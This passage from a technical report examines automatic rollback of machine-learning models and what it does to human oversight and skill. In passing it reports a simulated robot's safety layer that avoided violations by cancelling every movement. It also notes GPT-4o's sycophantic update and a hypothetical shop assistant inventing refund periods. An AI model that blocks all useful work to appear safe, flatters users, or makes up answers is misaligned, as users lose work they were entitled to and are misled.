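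The system can roll back only during a trial, so its poor results are evidence against rejecting a newly retrained model too readily. They are little evidence for or against withdrawing an update like OpenAI's GPT-4o release, which was not a response to drift.

### Acting on an upper limit on risk

Lamaakal and colleagues tested a controller that can restore an earlier version at any time. It relies on the upper limit on the current error rate described earlier, which comes from a random sample of labeled cases:

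U = observed error rate + √(ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of labels and δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. The limit stays valid if the controller decides as it goes how many labels to collect. For validity over the whole period of use, the controller also divides δ among the time steps, which widens the margin further.

If U is at most 20%, the controller can do nothing, recalibrate, adjust the model slightly without labels, or ask for more labels. It chooses based on its estimate of the type of drift and a table of how much each action usually helps. If U is above 20%, the controller hands cases to people and schedules a rollback. If it has rolled back within the last 400 steps, it retrains instead, unless it has also retrained within the last 800 steps. These waiting periods serve the same purpose as the holds above.

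The researchers tested the controller on tissue images from several hospitals and on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and other pictures of objects. "Unsafe steps" are those with an error rate above 20%, and recovery time is the number of steps from the start of the drift until the error rate falls back below 20%.

| Policy | Cost, tissue images | Unsafe steps, tissue images | Recovery time, tissue images | Unsafe steps, DomainNet | Recovery time, DomainNet |
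|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 63 | 260 |
| Constant small adjustments | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 6 | 110 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 14 | 132 |
| Declining uncertain cases | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 27 | 205 |
| Controller without the limit | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 11 | 141 |
| Controller with the limit | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 1 | 88 |

The full controller had the fewest unsafe steps and recovered fastest, at less than half the cost of constant adjustments. The results don't show how much of this came from rollback, because the experiments removed several parts of the controller in turn, but never rollback alone. The controller can also hand cases to people. The error rate covers only the cases the model still answers, so handing over difficult ones reduces the number of unsafe steps even if the model does not improve.

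A measure of safety that ignores lost work can be badly misleading. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for a simulated robot that cut rule violations by 98% to 100% on five of six tasks, but it did so by canceling the robot's movements, and the robot completed none of the tasks. Lamaakal and colleagues set a minimum share of cases that the model must answer, which guards against the most extreme form of this problem. An operator comparing rollback, retraining and waiting should also count the cases handed over and record what happened to them.

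The published settings are hard to reconcile with the results. The controller requests at most 64 labels at a time. With δ at 5%, the margin for 64 labels is about 30 percentage points, so U would be above 20% even if the model made no errors. Getting U below 20% would take more than 170 labels with no model errors. Unless the controller also counted labels from earlier steps, it should have constantly handed cases to people.

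The costs are also hard to reconcile with the recovery times. Each small adjustment costs 1 unit and the second policy in the table makes one at every step, so its total of 58 would mean a stream of 58 steps, which is shorter than its recovery time of 74 steps. The costs may have been rescaled, but as they stand, the figures are a weak basis for choosing a policy.

### The older version's risk

Error statistics for the current model, including a correct upper limit on its risk, do not show how risky the older model is. The controller restores a "previously validated" version, but that version was validated on earlier cases.

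The controller's table of expected benefits has the same weakness. For concept drift, it lists a drop in the error rate of about 6 percentage points from a rollback and about 10.5 from retraining. The researchers estimated these figures from artificial drift, which they created partly by swapping the correct labels of different classes. An older version learned the original labels, so restoring it should not help with that kind of change. The rollback's benefit may come from removing harmful adjustments made since the older version was saved, but an operator can't assume the same benefit elsewhere.

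The operator can fill this gap without collecting more labels by running the older version on the same sample. Suppose the current version gets 60 of 200 recent cases wrong and the older one gets 36 wrong. The older version's error rate is 18% on this sample, but with the margin of almost 9 points calculated earlier for 200 labels, its true rate could be as high as about 27%. The older version is very probably better, but the sample doesn't show that it meets the 20% standard. The operator could restore it and still have people check its answers until more labels arrive.

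### Checking before release and rolling back afterwards

Operators can avoid some rollbacks by stopping harmful versions before release. Qin and colleagues proposed four compatibility checks for new robot skills and tested them on a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They prepared 18 good new versions and 24 with deliberate faults, such as excessive permissions or a weaker ability to stop safely. The checks accepted all 18 good versions and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. The other six were borderline cases left for later stages of testing.

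According to the study, isolated tests missed 40% of the regressions, which appeared only when the new version ran in shadow, receiving the same live inputs as the current one.

The researchers then compared this staged process with installing every new version immediately, over six rounds of upgrades. In the last round, immediate installation led to unsafe activations in 60% of runs, and the staged process led to none. The robot completed 72.9% of its tasks with immediate installation and 67.4% with the staged process. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.094), or the staged process's caution could have lowered task completion.

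To simulate drift after activation, the researchers corrupted the robot's observations, delayed its signals or moved the objects. Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of these cases and failed in the rest, even though the previous version was always available in the simulation. These disturbances came from the robot's surroundings, and restoring an older skill does not remove them.

In the study of skill modules, Qin and colleagues deliberately damaged learned skills to test a check before release and a detector after release on the same system. The check stopped all 12 damaged versions, though the researchers note that their choice of threshold almost guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions. The detector, which flags dips in performance, caught nine of the 12. All three misses came from the same training run, so its reliability may vary a lot from one model to another.

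These rates can be used to estimate when a check is worthwhile. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new versions are harmful. The check stops all 50 but also rejects about 214 of the 950 good ones. The detector alone would let all 50 into service, catch about 37 of them after they had done some harm, and miss the rest. Compared with having no safeguard, the check pays if an average harmful version does more than

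214 / 50 = 4.3

times as much harm as an average good version does good. A hospital would probably exceed that ratio easily, because a bad score can cost lives and a slightly better one may change few decisions. In the experiments of Sadeghian and colleagues, a bad model cost some accuracy until the next cheap retraining, so rejecting good models mattered more.

The calculation is also valid only if the check detects the harm, and OpenAI's tests did not detect the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update. Checking before release therefore reduces the need for rollback, but an operator still needs a way to withdraw a version with faults that nobody thought to test for.

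## What automatic rollback does to human understanding

An automatic rollback can withdraw a bad version within minutes, before anyone has looked at it. That limits the harm, but the people responsible for the system may never learn what went wrong, and they get less practice at finding out. Users also have to adjust, because they have learned where one version tends to be wrong and are suddenly using another.

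The experiments by Sadeghian and colleagues measured predictions and costs, but not what people understood. Most evidence on understanding comes from other kinds of automation, such as navigation aids and software that helps doctors find polyps, so conclusions about rollback are partly inferred.

### Stopping the harm before finding the cause

*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of a Google handbook on running large services, advises engineers facing a major outage to get the service working as well as they can before they look for the cause. They might, for instance, move traffic away from broken servers. The chapter compares this to how novice pilots are taught that their first duty in an emergency is to fly the airplane.

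In O'Reilly's article on emergency measures, Jennifer Mace similarly argues that since diagnosis is hard to speed up, a team should judge itself by how quickly it ends the harm to users rather than how quickly it finds a perfect fix.

If a rollback doesn't require a diagnosis, it may not require a person either, and at night a program can act much sooner than a sleeping engineer. Google's *Incident management guide* recommends automating parts of the response where possible, so that staff can concentrate on solving the problem. Even *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic critique of automated control, accepts that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response.

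But Google's engineers also want staff to preserve evidence, such as logs, while they restore the service. A person rolling back a model may notice something odd and save it, whereas an automatic system saves only what its designers programmed it to save. Replacing the faulty version can erase its memory and the requests it was processing.

A rollback also provides some evidence about the cause. If the errors stop, the withdrawn version may have caused them. However, a rollback usually restarts the servers too, and it may happen just as traffic falls or a data feed recovers. If a program fails because it slowly fills its memory, restarting any version will help for a while, and the team may wrongly blame the latest release. Google's engineers warn about misleading tests in which something else changes at the same time.

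The cause can also return. In Mace's example, an engineer moves traffic away from a group of servers because a new release is causing errors. Half an hour later, the next group receives the same release and the errors come back.

Bainbridge describes a slower version of the problem. Automatic control can hide a developing fault from operators by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Suppose a hospital's system retrains its risk score every month and rolls back whenever the new version does worse. If a laboratory feed is gradually deteriorating, every new version may fail its trial. The error rate could look steady for a while because the system keeps restoring the same old version, even though the hospital has not had a successful update in six months. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously, so the hospital could display the number of failed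 updates next to the error rate.

### Skills that fade without use

Bainbridge mainly argues that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the hard parts, while removing the practice that prepared them. An operator of an automated chemical plant may have nothing to do for weeks and then have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, but the operator now has less, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results.

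Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Somebody who takes over suddenly has to act with much less information. Watching the automation is a poor substitute, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

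Engineers who look after AI models could lose practice in the same way. Suppose a team of six handles 12 incidents a year, with one engineer on each, so each engineer handles two. If automatic rollback ends nine of the 12, each engineer handles one every two years. The other three are incidents that a rollback could not fix, so they are probably harder than average. Today's engineers might still manage because of what they learned earlier, but Bainbridge worried that later generations would not have that experience.

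Bainbridge's paper argues mostly from industrial and aviation experience. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found the same problems in faster, more reliable technology. It relied on published or reported cases, so it is hard to tell how common the problems are.

Experiments give this some support. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task using an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from experts. When the program failed, people took longer to decide, and the slower decisions were associated with a poorer grasp of the situation. The amount of control they had kept strongly influenced how much of that grasp they lost. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cites this work to support the idea that a medium degree of automation is best because it keeps people involved, but adds that the few systematic studies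 have mixed results.

In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, where 1 means performance always improves with more automation and −1 means it always gets worse. While the automation worked, the average correlation was 0.51. After it broke down and people had to do the task themselves, the average was −0.34. More automation also made people lose track of the situation in five experiments, but it had no effect in four and the opposite effect in two.

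The trade-off was sharper when automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that made this change, the correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed, although the second figure appears to come from only two experiments. A system that shows an engineer which version is doing worse, along with the cases, only analyzes information, while an automatic rollback also chooses the action.

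Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues selected their studies reasonably, but doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones, and essentially unpredictable. The experiments also resemble rollback only loosely, because people in them had to resume a task that the automation had been doing, while an engineer rarely has to make the model's predictions by hand. The closest equivalent is when a rollback fails, or an alarm goes off with no good version left to restore, and the engineer has to diagnose a system that has usually repaired itself.

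### Doctors' skills after working with AI

Recent medical studies measured whether doctors get worse at colonoscopy after an AI has helped them with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps that could become cancer. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen.

The strongest sign of lost skill comes from a study of four Polish centers by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was not randomized, so a different mix of patients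 or a seasonal change could explain part of the fall.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find such a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

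| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The rise that seemed to remain afterwards disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. However, the trial does not rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on a study by Okumura and colleagues, also describes the evidence as reassuring.

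Loss of skill after AI assistance is therefore possible but far from established. The doctors in these medical studies all kept examining patients themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. An engineer whose system detects a fault, rolls back the model and closes the alarm may do no diagnosis at all, so any loss of skill could be greater than in the studies.

### What users know about a model's errors

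A nurse who has used a risk score for a year may know that it tends to miss surgical patients, and so check them more carefully. That knowledge helps make the score safe, but an update can make the knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who learns to trust a model's advice on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about those patients, even though the new model is more accurate overall.

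Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game. Online workers had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They could accept the advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or get the correct answer another way for no reward. Accepting everything earned nothing on average, because

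0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0.

To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on objects that were both blue and square. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update was compatible, meaning that the new version made errors only where the old one had. For others, the new version made new errors, and those teams scored lower than teams whose AI was never updated. Their scores settled again as they learned the new pattern, while workers with the compatible update improved.

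The rewards explain why a better model can produce a worse team. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the gain is 15 cents, less than the worker would lose by accepting one wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues chose a high penalty to imitate decisions where errors are serious. With a lower penalty, the better model would more easily make up for the confusion.

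They measure how well an update fits users' experience with a compatibility score,

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. Ordinary training does not ensure a high score. For six combinations of model and task, the researchers trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. The new model was better each time, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The Gemma update described earlier, in which the new version missed 217 of the 880 questions the old one had answered correctly, scores 0.75.

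Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that this can make an update more compatible without a significant loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility can reduce accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, since people see different cases. Its best variant improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, but the benefit varied widely between users.

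### Whether a rollback restores that knowledge

Nobody in Bansal and colleagues' experiment went back to the first version of Marvin, so it does not show whether people would have recovered their old knowledge. By their compatibility score, though, a rollback can disrupt users more than the original update did. For a rollback, the score is the number of cases both versions get right divided by the number the newer version gets right. If the newer version is more accurate, that divisor is larger than it was for the update, so the score is lower. Gemma 2 answered about 1,306 questions correctly, and Gemma 1.1 had answered 663 of those correctly, so a rollback to Gemma 1.1 scores only 0.51. Somebody who had learned to rely on Gemma 2 would find the older model wrong on almost half of the questions that Gemma 2 got right. Training for compatibility helps with both updates and rollbacks, because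 it raises the number of cases that both versions get right.

Users' current beliefs also matter. Suppose the older version of a hospital score misses 20 deteriorating patients a year, all of them surgical, and the current version misses 12, all of them elderly medical patients. Staff give extra attention to one of these groups and catch three quarters of the patients the score misses in that group.

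| Version in use | Group that staff watch | Missed by the score | Missed by the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, before the update | Surgical | 20 | 5 |
| Current, just after the update | Surgical | 12 | 12 |
| Current, a year later | Elderly medical | 12 | 3 |
| Older, after an unannounced rollback | Elderly medical | 20 | 20 |
| Older, after an announced rollback | Surgical | 20 | 5 |

If the hospital rolls back within a day or two of the update, staff are probably still watching surgical patients, and their old habits work again. After a year, they have learned the newer version's errors, so an unannounced rollback gives the worst yearly rate in the table. An announcement helps only if it tells staff which patients to watch, because those who joined during the year never learned the older version's weaknesses and the others may have forgotten them.

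The older version may also make different errors on today's patients, so the announcement should describe the errors that staff found in the test before the rollback.

### Alerts that nobody reads

Automatic rollback could make alerts less of a burden. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintain machine-learning models in areas such as chatbots, finance and autonomous vehicles. The engineers commonly worked on-call shifts of one or two weeks, and many complained of alerts about data problems that weren't harming the model. One estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and could remember only one in years that had justified getting up at night. People who get this many alerts tire of them or silence them, and can miss a real drop in performance.

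New engineers found the shifts especially hard. According to one interviewee, they "freak out in the first 2 rotations" because they don't know where to look, so they first accompany an experienced colleague. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of work on computer security, reports that fatigue peaks during handovers between shifts. An operator could therefore avoid scheduling releases just before a handover.

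If a system rolls back by itself, its alert can wait until the morning, but nobody may read it then either. A message that the system has restored the older version and the service is healthy looks like one of the 90%. One interviewee's company was trying to reduce alerts with a second model that factors in how often engineers acted on earlier alerts of the same type. Such a filter could learn to hide rollback notices, because engineers seldom need to act on a problem the system has already stopped.

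False alarms make this worse. In the earlier example, only 29% of alarms were real, and an engineer who investigates three needless rollbacks in a row may not look closely at the fourth. Sadeghian and colleagues' scoring formula omits this effect because it penalizes each alert equally, however many came before it. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that each detection needs a manual response. This is still true when the rollback is automatic, because someone has to find out whether it was justified.

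Another way to reduce alerts is to add up small signs of risk and alert staff only when the total is high enough. According to the security survey, companies claim in their documentation that this method greatly reduces alerts, but few peer-reviewed studies have evaluated commercial versions. This method would suit small oddities in the data better than rollbacks, which are rare enough that staff should get a separate alert for each one.

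### How engineers use older models

Five of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept an older or simpler model to fall back on. One said it was important to keep some model running, even a less profitable one. Many of the teams also released new models in stages. Retraining was often automatic, but engineers reviewed the results themselves before a model moved to the next stage. The study does not measure how often engineers switched to the fallback model or whether doing so helped.

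The interviews also show how a quick fix can replace understanding. Finding a fault in a model often took a long time, so engineers added rules to correct particular errors. One team's model failed to recognize the Egyptian president because his name can be spelled many ways. An engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings, since retraining would have meant relabeling the data. Such rules accumulate, and another engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. Similarly, after several unexplained rollbacks, a team could end up keeping the old version of a model without knowing why it must stay.

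Staff turnover also weakens a team's understanding. Several interviewees said that when the person who had set the limits for a data check left, colleagues had trouble interpreting those limits. The limits that trigger an automatic rollback are just as likely to stay in use after the people who chose them leave, so the team should record the reason for each limit next to its value.

### Designing a rollback that people can learn from

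The system should save evidence before it switches versions. For the shop's assistant, that means recent questions and answers, the product pages it retrieved, and the version and settings of every part. Inputs alone may not be enough to reproduce a fault. One that Anthropic found in 2025 depended on which calculations had run beforehand, so it helps to take one faulty server out of service and leave it running for inspection. Saving should not delay the rollback for long, so if copying everything takes an hour, the system can save the logs and one server, then switch. The saved conversations may contain personal information, so the operator should limit who can read them and delete them after the investigation.

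After a rollback, everybody who uses the model should learn when the version changed and how the restored version differs. A mark on the error graph is also useful for engineers. Google's engineers recommend marking deployments this way because it makes a link between a change and a fault easier to see. Without a mark for the rollback, somebody who looks at the graph a week later will see a short peak in errors that apparently went away by itself.

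When a message about a rollback goes to a whole team, everyone may assume that somebody else will investigate, so each rollback needs one named owner. Google opens a searchable ticket for every problem. A ticket like this gives the owner a place to record what they tested and found, and lets the next engineer check whether the same thing has happened before.

Besides the holds described earlier, which prevent needless retraining, the system should have a limit on rollbacks so that a person eventually has to look at the problem. A team might allow one automatic rollback of a release. If the same release returns and triggers another, the system restores the older version again and then blocks the release until its owner approves it. If the alarm continues with the older version in service, the release is probably not the cause, and the system should alert someone instead of trying a still older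 version.

Before a withdrawn version returns, its owner should have to explain the fault. Others should be able to test the explanation by checking that the withdrawn version fails on the saved cases and the corrected version does not. Google's engineers admit that definitive proof is often impossible in a live system, because a fault can have several causes and may appear only under certain conditions. If the explanation is only probable, the owner can release the corrected version to a small share of users and monitor it for that fault. Requiring certainty would keep some good versions out of service indefinitely.

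Finally, engineers need to practice investigating faults. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or use a simulator. A model team can put a fault into a test system, switch off automatic rollback, and have an engineer find the cause from the evidence the real system would save. The exercise also shows whether the real system saves the right evidence. Bainbridge warns that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the exercise should teach general ways of investigating rather than a fixed response. The team should use a test system because deliberately causing failures in the real one would teach people to distrust it.

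### Who may roll back

It makes sense to let more people withdraw a version than restore it. Mace wants any on-call engineer to feel able to use emergency measures at the slightest suspicion that they might help. That is reasonable only if the team has recently tested the rollback, including its effects on stored data. Restoring the withdrawn version is seldom urgent and can repeat the harm, so that decision can wait for the owner.

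When a hospital uses a model to score patients, the engineer on call may not know how switching versions would affect them. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend deciding in advance how people supervise the system, when a case goes to a person and what happens when a model fails. A hospital could let engineers switch versions immediately for a technical fault but require a senior doctor's agreement to change the alert threshold.

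Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article does not forbid automatic rollback, but an unannounced rollback is hard to reconcile with these requirements, because staff who don't know which version is running can hardly understand its limits.

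In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. A maker that wants its device to roll back automatically would do well to discuss this with the FDA while preparing the plan, including which versions the device may restore and how users will learn of a rollback.

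### One fault with and without these measures

Suppose the shop releases version 8 of its assistant on a Sunday. Every night from 2:00 to 3:00, a program rebuilds the shop's product pages, and some are blank during that hour. Version 7 passes a question to staff when it finds a blank page, but version 8 makes up a refund period. The shop receives 120 questions an hour at night, and version 8 gets 30% of them wrong during the rebuild. An automatic rollback restores version 7 at 2:25, after 50 questions and 15 wrong answers.

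| Time | Rollback alone | Rollback with the measures above |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2:25 | The system restores version 7 and deletes the servers that ran version 8 | The system saves the conversations and retrieved pages, keeps one server, then restores version 7 |
| Monday, 9:00 | An engineer tests version 8 on the complete pages, finds nothing wrong and assumes a false alarm | The owner sees the blank pages and reproduces the wrong answers; staff know that version 7 is back |
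| Monday, 14:00 | Version 8 returns | Version 8 stays out of service while engineers correct it |
| Tuesday, 2:25 | Second rollback, after 15 more wrong answers | Version 7 passes questions about blank pages to staff |
| Wednesday | Third rollback | The corrected version passes a test on the saved cases and returns |
| Thursday | Fourth rollback; an engineer notices that they all happen at the same time | The corrected version handles blank pages properly |
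| Wrong answers | 60 | 15 |

Without automatic rollback, version 8 would have given 36 wrong answers on Monday before the pages were complete again at 3:00. But an engineer called at 2:20 might have seen the blank pages and kept version 8 out of service. Automatic rollback alone results in fewer than 36 wrong answers on the first night, but the total reaches 45 on the third.

A limit on repeated rollbacks would have helped even without saved evidence. If the system had refused version 8 after the second rollback, the shop would have misled 30 customers instead of 60. The shop can also use the saved conversations to identify the 15 customers who received a wrong refund period. With rollback alone, it may have no way to find the 60 people it misled.
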